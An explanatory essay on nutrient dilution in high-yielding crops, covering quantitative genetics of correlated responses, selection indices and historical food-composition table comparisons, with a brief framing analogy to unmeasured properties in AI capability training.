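# Yield Breeding, Nutrient Dilution and the Decline of Unmeasured Traits: What Crop Evidence Shows and How Far It Applies to AI Training

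## Yield, nutrient concentration and the dilution effect

The dilution effect is a fall in a plant's nutrient concentration when the plant gains mass faster than it takes up nutrients. Agronomists have noted it since the 1940s, mostly in crops that received more fertiliser or water. A newer claim is that high-yielding cultivars (cultivated varieties) tend to carry less protein, iron or zinc per gram than the cultivars they replaced, although nobody set out to lower them. That claim bears on the general question of how improving what people measure affects what they don't measure.

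Crops offer an unusually good test because breeders have selected for yield for over a century, yields have risen, and seed collections preserve old cultivars, so a chemist can still measure the zinc in a nineteenth-century wheat. Donald Davis's *Declining Fruit and Vegetable Nutrient Composition* (2009) plotted American yields of 24 vegetables since 1960 or 1970 and found that all of them rose, at an average rate equivalent to a 1.8-fold increase over 30 years. Nobody has documented how much of that increase came from breeding and how much from farming practice.

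Capability training raises an AI model's scores on tasks such as mathematics, coding or following instructions, and developers tend to keep the changes that raise those scores. A property they neither train for nor test might then decline unnoticed, as mineral concentrations may have done in grain.

### How breeders choose a cultivar

A breeding programme crosses parents that differ, grows the offspring, discards most of them over several seasons of trials and releases the best survivor. The released cultivar often becomes a parent in later crosses, so the effects of each choice accumulate. The review *Emerging Trends in Wheat (Triticum spp.) Breeding* (2024) reports that wheat takes 6 to 13 years to go from cross to release and that yield "remains the major concern". Programmes differ in pace, and the University of Idaho slides *Breeding Self-Pollinated Crops* put release in year 14.

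The University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *How a New Wheat Cultivar is Developed* describes one such programme year by year. The programme begins with 600 to 900 crosses in a greenhouse. After a year of seed increase, the field work runs as follows.

| Year | What the breeders grow | What decides which plants continue |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | Mixed populations at the site with the harshest winters | Winter survival, stem rust (a fungal disease), Hessian fly resistance |
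| 5 | 45,000 rows, each from a single head of wheat | Plant type, disease resistance |
| 6 | 1,500–1,800 plots | Plant type, yield, disease resistance, flour protein, dough mixing |
| 7 | 285 lines at several locations | Plant type, yield, disease resistance, end-use quality |
| 8 | 56 lines in larger trials | The same, with further rust and fly tests |
| 9–12 | 60 lines a year, including established cultivars for comparison | The same, with a test for wheat streak mosaic virus |

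On average, the breeders look at more than 100,000 lines to find one cultivar, and they test it in over 100 combinations of place and season before release. From year seven onward, the laboratory also mills and bakes the harvested grain. The tests include flour protein because it affects how dough behaves, but they don't include any minerals or vitamins at any stage.

British wheat trials record a similar set of traits. *Winter wheat varieties not added to the recommended list*, a data sheet for 2026/27, lists resistance to lodging (falling over before harvest), straw length, ripening date and resistance to sprouting. It also lists measures of grain quality, including protein content, specific weight (how heavily the grain packs) and the Hagberg falling number, a test for the enzyme activity caused by sprouting, which spoils bread.

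Vegetable breeders serve a different market, where size, appearance and keeping quality affect the price, but yield still matters. *Combining ability and heterosis analysis for mineral content in the leafy vegetable* gives a high yield of leaves as the main objective for leafy vegetables, but its introduction doesn't say whether this aim conflicts with mineral content. Some breeders name nutritional quality as a goal, though Davis describes this as a recent development that generally concerns a single nutrient at a time.

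### Three meanings of "unmeasured"

The claim that breeders "ignored" nutrition conflates three situations. The simplest is that of zinc in the Nebraska scheme, where breeders have no zinc figures when they make their selections and so cannot deliberately select for or against it. Zinc concentration will change only by chance, or because genes or physiology link it to a trait the breeders do select. Quantitative genetics has an equation for the size of this linked change, called the correlated response. The lack of measurement does not itself lower zinc, which could just as easily rise if the selected trait were linked to higher zinc.

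Yellow rust, a fungal disease of wheat, differs in that testers score it and sometimes accept a poor score. The Agriculture and Horticulture Development Board (AHDB), which publishes Britain's lists of recommended cereals, added wheats susceptible to yellow rust to its 2026/27 list. In *The new Recommended Lists (RL) is packed full of options*, AHDB justifies the decision on the grounds that the new wheats yield more than the current ones. The people choosing the wheats knew they were susceptible and judged that the higher yield outweighed this.

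European law would also allow a gain in yield to offset a loss in nutrition. The Council of the EU's *Regulation on plant reproductive material* (2026), a compromise text that member states' representatives approved in July, requires that a new variety's characteristics, "taken as a whole", improve on those of registered varieties. It lists eight characteristics, with yield first and "quality or nutritional characteristics" seventh, though the article does not weight them by order. A wheat variety with a higher yield but less iron could therefore pass. The Brussels Times' *EU strikes deal on plant material rules, balancing biodiversity and innovation* (2026) reported that this value test would remain mandatory for agricultural plants other than turf grasses, for potato and for vine, a list that does not include vegetables.

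Breeders can also select against nutrients indirectly. Ash is the mineral residue left after flour burns, so a programme that selects wheat for low ash selects against minerals, even if its criteria don't include iron or zinc.

These situations call for different remedies. Where breeders had no zinc data, a zinc test gives them something to act on. Testers already score yellow rust, so more testing would do little about it; they would have to give resistance more weight against yield. Where buyers pay for low ash, a mineral test would only document the loss until the buyers changed their specification. The term *unmeasured trait* properly applies to cases like zinc in Nebraska, where nobody records the trait when breeders make their selections, even if someone measures it later.

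### Concentration, content and water

Nutrient concentration is the amount of a nutrient per unit weight of food, such as milligrams of zinc per kilogram of grain. Content is the total amount in a grain, a plant or a hectare's harvest. One can rise while the other falls. In *Grain Mineral Accumulation Changes in Chinese Maize Cultivars Released in Different Decades*, heavier grain contained more nitrogen, iron, zinc and other minerals in total but less per gram, because mineral content increased more slowly than grain weight.

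Nutrient concentration matters to a person who eats the same weight of maize every day, because they get less zinc when it falls. A district that has to feed itself from a fixed area of land is more concerned with the total zinc it harvests, which may rise even as concentration falls. People get more zinc from that larger harvest only if they eat the extra grain.

Weight also needs defining, because fresh plants are about 90% water, according to Groen Kennisnet, a Dutch knowledge site on agriculture. Drying them in an oven at 70°C removes the water and leaves dry matter. Carbon, oxygen and hydrogen make up about 96% of this dry matter, and all the other nutrients make up the remaining 4%.

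Small changes in water content can therefore look like large changes in nutrition. Suppose a vegetable goes from 90% water to 92% while the composition of its dry tissue stays the same. A 100-gram serving now contains 8 grams of dry matter instead of 10, so the person eating it gets 20% less of every mineral. The extra water causes this drop, and a comparison by dry weight would show no difference. For this reason, studies of whether growth has outpaced mineral uptake normally use dry weight, as do the raspberry figures below.

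### Environmental dilution in raspberry plants

Environmental dilution, the long-established form of the effect, occurs when fertiliser, water or other growing conditions increase plant mass faster than nutrient uptake. Wesley Jarrell and R. B. Beverly reviewed the evidence in 1981 in *The Dilution Effect in Plant Nutrition Studies*. Researchers had cited their review more than 180 times by 2008, but Davis observes that few mentions of the effect include a reference, which suggests that researchers consider it common knowledge.

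One of their examples, which Davis retells, comes from a 1979 experiment on red raspberries by Hughes, Chaplin and Martin. The soil already held 12 parts per million of phosphorus. The experimenters added no phosphorus for some plants, 22 parts per million for others and 44 for the rest, and let them grow for eight months. Plant dry matter rose by 37% at the middle dose and by 119% at the high dose. At the high dose, phosphorus was about 20% more concentrated than in the unfertilised plants, while the other eight minerals measured were all less concentrated, usually by 20% to 55%.

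A little arithmetic shows what happened inside those plants. Concentration is uptake divided by dry mass, so:

new concentration ÷ old concentration = (new uptake ÷ old uptake) ÷ (new mass ÷ old mass)

The high dose made the plants 2.19 times as heavy. If they had taken up the same amount of a mineral as before, its concentration would have fallen by 54%, to 1/2.19 of the old level. When a mineral's concentration fell by only 20%, the plants had absorbed 75% more of it (0.80 × 2.19 = 1.75). When the concentration fell by 55%, the total amount in the plants barely changed (0.45 × 2.19 = 0.99). Phosphorus concentration rose by 20%, so the total amount of phosphorus rose to about 2.6 times its former level (1.20 × 2.19).

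So a plant can gain minerals while their concentration in its tissue falls, as happened with most of the minerals here. Uptake rose by three quarters even where concentration fell by 20%, and the soil need not have been depleted. The experiment is limited as evidence about food because Davis reports these figures for raspberry plants, not the berries people eat.

Terman and Allen (1974), in *Accretion and Dilution of Nutrients in Young Corn*, found the same pattern in maize on infertile soil. They varied nitrogen, phosphorus or potassium while holding the other two constant. The nutrient they increased became more concentrated with each larger dose, while extra growth diluted the other two. A nutrient's concentration rises only if uptake increases faster than the plant's mass, so even the added nutrient can be diluted. Groen Kennisnet points out that this can happen when a plant is very short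 of a mineral and a new supply sets off a lot of growth.

### The claim about genes

Genetic dilution is a fall in nutrient concentration that comes with higher-yielding genotypes grown under the same conditions. Davis introduced the term in *Trade-Offs in Agriculture and Nutrition* (2005), an essay for the Institute of Food Technologists. Breeders have a compact way to state how it differs from the effect of fertiliser. In *Emerging Trends in Wheat (Triticum spp.) Breeding* it reads:

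P = E + G + G×E

P is the phenotype, the plant or harvest the grower sees. E is the environment, G is the genotype, and G×E is the interaction between them, since a genotype can behave differently in different environments. Environmental dilution works through E and genetic dilution through G. Researchers can isolate genetic dilution only by holding E constant, which means growing old and new cultivars side by side. The interaction complicates these comparisons because a cultivar might dilute its minerals in one soil but not in another. Davis expects both kinds of dilution to occur at once, and thinks better growing conditions might offset some of the genetic dilution.

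There is reason to expect selection for yield to dilute nutrients, because it is largely selection for carbohydrate, which usually makes up 80% to 90% of a harvest's dry weight. Davis argues that nothing guarantees that dozens of other nutrients will increase in proportion. A plant also needs more energy to make protein than carbohydrate, so a genotype that makes less protein per gram may have more energy left to fill grain.

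But the raspberry arithmetic shows that a larger harvest need not have a lower nutrient concentration, and national harvest data illustrate how far nutrient uptake can keep pace with yield. Bai, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term trends in grain yield and main nutrient contents*, assembled Chinese figures for rice, wheat and maize from 1980 to 2024. Average wheat yields rose from 2.45 tonnes per hectare in 1980–1984 to 5.83 in 2020–2024. If protein per hectare had not risen, the protein concentration would have dropped from 13.5 grams per 100 grams to about 5.7, but it averaged 13.9 in 2020–2024. The line they fitted through all the wheat samples does show protein declining over time, but the year of harvest accounts for only 0.4% of the variation. Cultivars and fertiliser practice both changed over those decades, so the data cannot separate genetic dilution from environmental dilution,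 or either from the effect of fertiliser, which may have kept protein up.

Evidence on individual cultivars is also mixed. *Did Wheat Breeding Simultaneously Alter Grain Concentrations of Macro- and Micro-Nutrient* reports that nitrogen, phosphorus, potassium, copper and manganese declined as yield increased across 145 Chinese wheats. It also cites earlier work on wild emmer, a relative of wheat, in which some plants combined high grain yield with very high zinc, iron and protein. If such plants exist, high yield does not necessarily entail low mineral concentration.

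Not every decline in nutrient concentration is caused by dilution. *Historical shifting in grain mineral density of landmark rice and wheat cultivars* found that Indian rice cultivars released since the 1960s contained progressively less phosphorus, calcium, iron, zinc and copper. Their yields in the trial had not risen significantly, so the researchers concluded that dilution could not explain the loss. The soil held adequate nutrients, and they suspected that the newer cultivars had become less able to take up minerals.

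## How selecting for one trait changes another

Quantitative genetics, the study of traits that many genes influence, has formulas for how much selection on one trait, such as yield, changes another, such as grain zinc. *Introduction to Quantitative Genetics* (Falconer and Mackay, 1996) contains the classic textbook account. The direction of the change in the second trait depends on its genetic correlation with the first, which can be positive, negative or zero.

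### The breeder's equation

For selection on a single trait, the response is:

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the average of the chosen parents minus the average of the population they came from. The response, R, is the next generation's average minus that same population average. The heritability, h², is the fraction of the trait's total variance that is additive genetic variance, which comes from gene effects that add up and so pass reliably from parents to offspring. Rogers (2023) explains in *Response to Natural Selection on a Quantitative Character* that R tends to be smaller than S because heritability rarely equals 1. For example, a wheat line may top its trial partly because it grew on better soil, which its offspring won't inherit.

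LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* describes an experiment on stalk-eyed flies, whose eyes sit at the ends of long stalks. In each generation, Wilkinson measured 50 males per population and bred from the 10 with the highest ratio of stalk length to body length in some populations, and the 10 with the lowest in others. Each round of selection shifted the parents' average ratio by about 0.024, so ten rounds in both directions give a total selection differential (S) of 0.48. The males ended with average ratios of 1.29 in the long-stalk populations and 1.14 in the short-stalk ones. Dividing that gap of 0.15 by 0.48 gives a heritability of about 0.31.

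Wilkinson chose the females at random. Their ratios diverged anyway, to 0.90 and 0.82.

### The correlated response

The change in the females is a correlated response, which is easy to predict wrongly. *Selection on Multiple Traits* (Walsh, 2023) gives an example in which trait x has a heritability of 0.5 and trait y has a heritability of 0.3. A breeder selects on x, and the chosen parents exceed the population average by 10 in x. Because the traits tend to go together, the parents also exceed the average by 5 in y. The expected response in x is 0.5 × 10 = 5. Applying the same equation to y would give 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, but the true response in y could be positive, negative or zero. Good growing conditions may have raised both traits in the parents.

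What counts is the breeding value, the sum of the gene effects that a plant can pass on. Walsh therefore asks how much the breeding value of y changes, on average, for each unit of change in the breeding value of x. This slope is r_g × σ_Ay ÷ σ_Ax, where r_g is the genetic correlation and the two σ terms are the standard deviations of the breeding values. Multiplying the slope by the response in x gives the correlated response:

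CR = i × h_x × h_y × r_g × σ_py

The selection intensity, i, is S measured in standard deviations of the selected trait. It rises as breeders keep a smaller share of the population, and is about 1.4 when they keep the best fifth. The terms h_x and h_y are the square roots of the heritabilities of traits x and y, and σ_py is the standard deviation of trait y as measured in the field, including the effects of the environment.

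We can use the flies to check this reasoning. If males and females have equal genetic variance, the slope equals r_g, so the genetic correlation between the sexes is the female gap divided by the male gap, which is 0.08 ÷ 0.15, or about 0.53.

### A worked example with grain zinc

The following figures are illustrative and do not describe a real programme. Breeders select wheat for yield with an intensity of 1.4. For yield h_x is 0.6, and for zinc h_y is 0.7. Grain zinc starts at 34 mg/kg with a standard deviation of 3 mg/kg, and the genetic correlation between yield and zinc is −0.3. One cycle of selection then changes zinc by:

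1.4 × 0.6 × 0.7 × (−0.3) × 3 = −0.53 mg/kg

The result can differ even when the breeders do the same thing. In every row below, they select equally hard for yield and ignore zinc.

| Genetic correlation | Change per cycle | Zinc after ten cycles | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.53 mg/kg | 28.7 mg/kg | −16% |
| 0 | 0 | 34.0 mg/kg | 0 |
| +0.3 | +0.53 mg/kg | 39.3 mg/kg | +16% |

So the theory predicts no general decline in unmeasured traits. In the first row's example, breeders who selected equally hard for zinc instead of yield would gain about 2.1 mg/kg of zinc per cycle, four times the amount lost by selecting for yield.

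Some genetic correlations are negative and others are positive. A table from Macmillan, adapted from Falconer and Mackay, gives a correlation of −0.38 between a cow's milk yield and the percentage of butterfat in her milk, which resembles dilution in grain. In chickens, egg weight has a correlation of −0.31 with egg production but +0.42 with body weight. Pigs that gain weight faster also tend to gain it more efficiently, with a correlation of +0.69.

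### Predictions over many generations

The ten-cycle figures assume that the genetic correlation never changes. Bohren, Hill and Robertson (1966), in *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection*, collected experiments in which it apparently changed. In one, Falconer selected mice for growth on a rich or a poor diet and measured how the same stock grew on the other. The results fitted genetic correlations of 0.67 and 0.65 for the first four generations, but 1.25 in one case and −0.02 in the other for generations 5 to 13. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so by then the original formula no longer described the mice. Other experiments matched the theory well, including one that selected fruit flies for wing and thorax length.

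Bohren and colleagues used a computer model to study how such a shift could happen. Suppose one gene has a variant that raises both traits, and another has a variant that raises trait 1 but lowers trait 2. If the variants are equally common and have effects of the same size, they cancel out and the genetic correlation is zero. The researchers started both variants at a frequency of 20% and simulated nine generations of selection. Selecting for trait 1 made both variants spread at the same rate, so they continued to cancel out and trait 2 did not change. Selecting for trait 2 made the first variant more common and the second rarer. They no longer cancelled out, and trait 1 rose by 0.77 standard deviations.

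A genetic correlation of zero between yield and zinc could also become positive or negative after several cycles. Bohren and colleagues concluded that predictions of correlated responses probably fail much sooner than predictions for the selected trait, and that breeders would need new estimates each generation. Walsh (2016), in *Univariate and Multivariate Selection*, considers the starting variances usually good enough for a few generations but nearly useless over the long term. The 16% loss in the table therefore illustrates how small losses could add up, but it is a poor forecast for any actual wheat.

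### Many traits at once

Breeders usually select on several traits together, and each selected trait can affect all the others. Russell Lande published an equation for this in 1979:

Δz = Gβ

Δz is the list of changes in the trait averages over one generation. G, the genetic covariance matrix, is a square table with each trait's additive genetic variance on the diagonal and the genetic covariance of each pair of traits elsewhere. A covariance has the same sign as the correlation but keeps the traits' units. β is the list of selection gradients. Each is the slope of the chance of becoming a parent against one trait, with the others held fixed, like the gradient that an AI training step follows. Lande and Stevan Arnold showed in 1983 how to estimate β by regression, and Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, credits their paper with stimulating a "cottage industry"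 of field studies.

Lecture notes from the University of Connecticut give a real G matrix for body and tail vertebra counts in Californian garter snakes. The genetic variances are 35.5 for the body and 37.3 for the tail, with a covariance of 11.4. Suppose selection acts on the body alone, with a gradient of 0.1. The body gains 35.5 × 0.1, or about 3.5 vertebrae, and the tail gains 11.4 × 0.1, or about 1.1, even though selection does not act on it directly.

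Treating traits separately can give badly wrong predictions. In an example from Walsh, the selected parents average 10 units less oil, 10 more protein and 100 more yield than the population. Applying the breeder's equation to each trait separately predicts changes of −4.5 in oil, +2.7 in protein and +35.3 in yield, while the full equation predicts −13.6, +12.3 and +65.1. Protein rises even though its gradient is negative, meaning that direct selection acted to lower it.

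Selection on some traits also changed another in a wild population of Darwin's finches. Of 634 medium ground finches measured in 1976, only 15% survived to 1977. Selection favoured heavier birds and deeper bills, and if anything slightly favoured shorter bills. Average bill length nevertheless rose from 10.63 mm to 10.95 mm in the next generation. LibreTexts attributes this to bill length's strong genetic correlations with weight (0.95) and bill depth (0.90).

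In a wheat programme that selects only for yield, the gradient for zinc is zero, so the change in zinc is the covariance of yield and zinc multiplied by the gradient for yield. Predicting that change requires knowing the covariance, but Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) point out that Lande's equation covers only measured traits. Researchers can estimate the covariance by comparing yield in parent plants with zinc in their offspring. A programme that doesn't measure zinc lacks the data to do this, so its breeders can change zinc without being able to predict whether it will rise or fall.

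### Sources of genetic correlation

The University of New England's *Genetic Correlation Genotype by Environment Interaction* gives two genetic reasons why traits vary together. One is pleiotropy, where the same gene influences both traits. The other is linkage, where separate genes for the two traits lie close together on a chromosome, so offspring tend to inherit them together.

Chromosomes exchange segments when a plant makes pollen and egg cells. This recombination gradually separates linked genes, so a breeder who grows enough offspring may find a plant with the high-yield variant but without the low-zinc one beside it. Recombination cannot, however, separate the effects of a single pleiotropic gene.

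Lande (1984), in *The genetic correlation between characters maintained by selection, linkage and inbreeding*, calculated how much correlation between two traits can persist without pleiotropy, when no gene affects both. In the model, natural selection strongly favoured certain combinations of the traits. The genetic correlation settled at only about 0.03 when the genes recombined freely, but reached about 0.63 with very tight linkage or a high level of inbreeding. Wheat and rice mostly pollinate themselves, which is an extreme form of inbreeding, so associations between separate genes should last longer in them than in maize. But unlike selection in the model, breeders without zinc data don't favour any particular combination of yield and zinc. If the same negative correlation recurs in many unrelated cultivars, pleiotropy seems a more likely explanation than linkage.

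Competition for a limited resource can make many genes pleiotropic at once. *Grain Protein Content and Grain Yield in the WA Environment* (2021), from the Australian breeding company AGT, describes this effect in wheat. The available nitrogen limits how much protein a crop can make. A variety that uses water more efficiently makes more carbohydrate and loads it into the grain, so the protein percentage falls even if total protein stays level or rises. A gene that directly affects only water use can therefore lower the protein percentage.

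The argument also applies to minerals, by the same arithmetic as in the raspberry plants. Yield and mineral concentration will have a negative genetic correlation whenever uptake rises less than proportionally with yield across genotypes. Nutrient concentrations therefore tend to fall when breeders select for yield, which need not be true of other unmeasured traits.

### Yield and protein in cereals

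Protein has been measured for longer than any other nutrient because millers and bakers pay for it. Simmonds (1995), in *The relation between yield and protein in cereal grain*, assembled 106 regressions of yield on protein concentration across cereal genotypes. They confirmed that higher-yielding genotypes have lower protein concentrations, but also showed that these genotypes produce more protein per hectare.

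Simmonds estimated that each additional tonne of protein came with about 15 to 25 additional tonnes of grain. The extra grain therefore contains only about 4% to 7% protein, compared with the 10% to 15% that Shewry (2024) gives as typical of wheat and other cereals. Suppose a cultivar yields 5 tonnes per hectare at 12% protein, or 0.6 tonnes of protein. At the middle of Simmonds's range, a sixth tonne of grain adds 0.05 tonnes of protein and lowers the protein content of the whole harvest to 10.8%. This probably overstates the fall somewhat, because Simmonds fitted a line that predicts yield from protein. When the data are scattered, using such a line to predict protein from yield makes protein appear to fall faster with yield than it does.

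The usual explanation is that protein takes more energy to make. Simmonds's results are consistent with this but don't establish it, and Simmonds wrote that "no simple physiological interpretation is available" for the pattern. AGT attributes the same decline to a shortage of nitrogen. The difference matters in practice because extra fertiliser would relieve a nitrogen shortage but would not reduce the energy needed to make protein.

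The trade-off between yield and protein is not absolute. Some wheats contain more protein than expected from their yield. Breeders call this difference grain protein deviation, and Shewry reviews it as one route to raising protein. The genetic correlation between yield and protein is negative but much weaker than −1, so it is possible to improve both traits.

### Chance loss of variants

A trait can also change without any genetic correlation, because a breeding programme passes on only the variants that its few chosen parents happen to carry. Geneticists call this random change drift. Suppose one in ten inbred lines carries a variant that raises zinc and has no effect on yield. If breeders choose ten lines as parents, the chance that none of them has the variant is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With 50 parents, the chance drops to about 0.5%. Once the variant is lost, breeders can recover it only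 by crossing with a plant from outside the programme or waiting for a new mutation.

Drift is as likely to eliminate a variant that lowers zinc as an equally common one that raises it, so across many independent programmes the average would stay roughly the same while individual programmes moved apart. Bohren and colleagues cite an experiment on bristle numbers in fruit flies whose results were so erratic that the experimenters suspected drift matters a good deal when the genetic correlation is low. Drift could therefore explain a decline in one programme, but it is a poor explanation for similar declines in many separate programmes unless they shared the same few parents.

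### When undirected change does harm

Whether random change makes a neglected trait worse depends on where the trait started. LibreTexts compares an evolving population to a hill climber who heads up the nearest slope and stops at the top. Any step from the top leads down, but a random step on a straight slope is equally likely to lead up or down. Wolf et al. describe an evenly rising plane on which individuals away from the average are as likely to be uphill as downhill. Their surface relates a trait to the developmental factors behind it and does not represent fitness, but the geometry is the same.

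*Are responses to artificial selection for reproductive fitness characters consistently asymmetrical* explains that past selection for reproductive fitness should have made the gene variants that increase it common. For example, a trait might depend on 20 genes, each with a good and a bad version. If a plant has the good version of 18, a mutation that switches one gene at random has a 90% chance of making the trait worse. If it has the good version of 10, the chance is 50%.

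Grain zinc probably does not meet this condition. Natural selection on the wild ancestors of wheat favoured plants that reproduced well, and the zinc level that suits a seedling need not be the best one for people. Someone whose diet is short of zinc would benefit from more of it, so random changes in the grain's zinc level would help that person about as often as they hurt. Flavour is probably more vulnerable to random changes, because earlier growers could taste their crops and save seed from the ones they liked.

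The fact that breeders don't measure minerals is a weak reason to expect them to decline. A negative genetic correlation with yield is a much stronger reason, and selecting for yield would then lower zinc even in a crop whose zinc content had never been near a good level.

### Selection indices

A breeder who does measure zinc still has to decide how much yield to give up for it. A selection index combines the measurements into one score:

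I = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a measured trait and each b is its weight in the score. The breeder first sets w, the value of one unit of genetic improvement in each trait. The weights that maximise the expected gain in total value are b = P⁻¹Gw, where P is the matrix of variances and covariances in the traits as measured. The formula gives less weight to measurements that mostly reflect the environment, and uses each trait as evidence about the traits that correlate with it. Fairfield Smith devised the method for plants in 1936, and Hazel applied it to animals in 1943.

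Including a trait in an index does not guarantee that it will improve. If the values in w are high for yield and low for zinc, selecting on the best index may still reduce zinc. Britain's cereal testers made a similar trade when they accepted more yellow rust in exchange for yield.

Kempthorne and Nordskog introduced a stricter version in 1959. Their restricted index maximises the gain in the other traits while keeping the expected genetic change in a named trait at zero. The calculation for the wheat example measures both traits in standard deviations and assumes that growing conditions affect yield and zinc independently. The genetic covariance of yield and zinc is −0.3 × 0.6 × 0.7 = −0.126, and the genetic variance of zinc is 0.7² = 0.49. If yield has a weight of 1 in the index, zinc needs a weight of 0.126 ÷ 0.49, or about 0.26, to offset the decline in zinc that selecting for yield would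 cause.

Holding zinc steady in this way reduces the yield gain by 9%, from about 0.50 standard deviations per cycle to 0.46. The loss grows steeply as the correlation strengthens, and at −0.7 it would be about half the yield gain. Holding iron, magnesium and other nutrients steady as well can only reduce the gain further or leave it unchanged. The breeder must also measure each added nutrient in enough related plants to estimate its genetic covariances, which are needed to calculate the weights.

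## Published food tables compared across decades

Britain published its first national table of the nutrients in foods in 1940, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) published one in 1950. Both describe food from before the yield increases of the past sixty years. If breeding for yield has lowered nutrient concentrations, later editions should list lower values, and researchers in several countries have checked whether they do.

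### How the comparison works

A researcher picks foods that appear in both an old and a new table and calculates a ratio for each nutrient:

R = new concentration ÷ old concentration

An R of 0.85 means that the concentration fell by 15%. The ratio for a single food is often unreliable because either table may be based on very few samples, so researchers calculate R for dozens of foods and take the median. Some prefer the geometric mean, which treats a doubling and a halving as equal and opposite changes, but a few extreme foods can shift it much more than they shift the median.

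Researchers also have to correct for water. Davis, Epp and Riordan (2004), in *Changes in USDA Food Composition Data for 43 Garden Crops*, give mustard greens as an unusually clear example. Their dry matter rose from 7.8% in the 1950 table to 9.2% in the 1999 table, an increase of 18%. Protein rose from 2.3 to 2.7 grams per 100 grams, an apparent gain of 17%. Multiplying the 1950 protein figure by 9.2 ÷ 7.8 adjusts it to the 1999 moisture level and raises it to 2.7 grams, so the gain disappears. Calcium fell from 220 to 103 milligrams, a loss of 53% before the correction and 60% after it.

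### Forty-three American garden crops

The same study compared 39 vegetables, three kinds of melon and strawberries, all raw. Davis and his co-authors chose common home-garden crops listed in both tables, without regard to their nutrient values. They compared all 13 nutrients that appeared in both tables. Six had a median ratio reliably below 1, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a result.

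| Nutrient | Median R | 95% confidence interval | Median change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein | 0.94 | 0.86–0.99 | −6% |
| Phosphorus | 0.91 | 0.78–0.95 | −9% |
| Iron | 0.85 | 0.67–0.94 | −15% |
| Vitamin C | 0.85 | 0.71–0.98 | −15% |
| Calcium | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 | −16% |
| Riboflavin (vitamin B2) | 0.62 | 0.54–0.84 | −38% |

The other seven (energy, fat, carbohydrate, ash, vitamin A, thiamin and niacin) showed no reliable change, though this does not rule one out. The median for vitamin A was 18% lower in 1999, but only 28 foods contained enough of it to compare, and their ratios varied widely. The study could not cover zinc or magnesium because the comparison required values from both years.

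Results for single foods are much less certain. The 1950 table gave no standard errors, which indicate how far a reported average may lie from the true one. Davis and colleagues therefore analyzed the 256 ratios with usable data under two assumptions. If the 1950 averages were as precise as those of 1999, 42% of the ratios were indistinguishable from 1. If they were half as precise, the share rose to 64%. Under either assumption, about 28% of the ratios that differed reliably from 1 were above it, so some foods appear to have gained nutrients.

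After the correction for water, carrots had 2.27 times as much vitamin A in 1999 as in 1950. Breeders had spent those decades selecting carrots for a darker orange. The orange pigment is mainly beta-carotene, from which the body makes vitamin A, so breeders could select for the nutrient by eye. Vitamin A also rose threefold in sweet potatoes, the other visibly orange crop in the study. In the remaining 11 foods with usable vitamin A figures, the ratio of 1999 to 1950 levels averaged 0.74.

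About 40% of the 1999 values came from two samples or fewer, which the medians don't show. For pumpkin and dandelion greens, the 1999 table lists no samples and gives the same calcium and iron values as the 1950 table. If the compilers copied the old figures, these foods pull the median towards 1 and could hide part of a real decline.

### British tables from 1940 to 2019

The first of these comparisons, *Historical changes in the mineral content of fruits and vegetables* (Mayer, 1997), used British food tables to compare 20 fruits and 20 vegetables from the 1930s with the same foods from the 1980s. Calcium, magnesium, copper and sodium had fallen significantly in vegetables, and magnesium, iron, copper and potassium in fruit. Phosphorus had not changed significantly in either.

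But Mayer compared fresh weights, and the newer fruit contained more water. When Davis recalculated the figures by dry weight and used medians, none of the declines in fruit remained significant, though the declines in calcium, magnesium and copper in vegetables did.

White and Broadley (2005) used dry weights from the start and examined both British and American foods. Davis combined their results with those for the 43 garden crops, leaving out carbohydrate, and counted 33 median ratios. Of these, 25 were below 1, 11 of them significantly, and eight were slightly above 1, none significantly. The British results add less independent support than they seem to, because about 40% of White and Broadley's British ratios match Mayer's and evidently come from the same data.

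A later update, *Historical changes in the mineral content of fruit and vegetables* (Mayer, Trenchard and Rayns, 2021), split the period in two by comparing 29 fruits and vegetables that had new analyses in the 1940, 1991 and 2019 editions. It corrected for water content and calculated geometric means.

| Mineral | 1940–1991 | 1991–2019 | 1940–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | −32.2% | −28.7% | −51.7% |
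| Iron | −22.8% | −35.5% | −50.2% |
| Copper | −60.1% | +29.2% | −49.1% |
| Magnesium | −23.3% | +17.8% | −9.7% |
| Potassium | −6.1% | +1.5% | −4.7% |
| Calcium | −5.5% | +3.2% | −2.5% |
| Phosphorus | +9.6% | −8.3% | +0.5% |

Over the whole period, the declines in sodium, iron, copper and magnesium were significant. Steady dilution by ever higher-yielding cultivars does not fit these figures well, because magnesium regained much of what it had lost, and potassium, calcium and phosphorus hardly changed in 80 years. Mayer and colleagues suggest specific causes for the losses of iron and copper, the two largest among nutritionally important minerals. Suppliers may now wash soil off vegetables more thoroughly, which would lower the iron readings, and copper fungicides may have contaminated the earlier samples.

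The newer samples may also include many more imports, because British growers supplied 42% of the country's fruit and vegetables in 1987 and 22% in 2013.

Britain's Department of Health found "no evidence of major changes" in nutrient content when it reviewed its own survey in 2013. Mayer and colleagues dispute this, but the two sides were partly discussing different periods. The department compared its new results with data mostly from the 1980s. For roughly that period, the table above shows only two significant changes, a fall in iron and a rise in magnesium. Most of the copper loss had happened earlier.

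### Australian and Finnish comparisons

Cunningham, Milligan and Trevisan (2002) compared Australian food-table values for 44 fruits and vegetables from the 1980s and 2000s and found no consistent change. In Mayer and colleagues' summary of the data, iron and zinc fell while magnesium, sodium, potassium and calcium rose.

Rangan, Jenkins and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal changes in mineral content of fruit, vegetables and grains*, repeated the exercise with the 1991 and 2022 databases. They matched 115 foods but compared only the 53 that laboratories had re-analysed in the meantime. Iron fell by 55% in fruit, 17% in vegetables and 13% in grains. Zinc fell by 46% in fruit and 11% in vegetables but rose by 36% in grains. Magnesium in fruit rose by 27%.

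The percentage falls for fruit look large because fruit contains so little iron and zinc. The 55% fall in iron was 0.2 milligrams per 100 grams, and the 46% fall in zinc was 0.1 milligrams. Rangan and colleagues concluded that any real losses were unlikely to have much effect on people's nutrition. These comparisons begin in the 1980s or in 1991, after much of the growth in yields, so they do not contradict an earlier decline.

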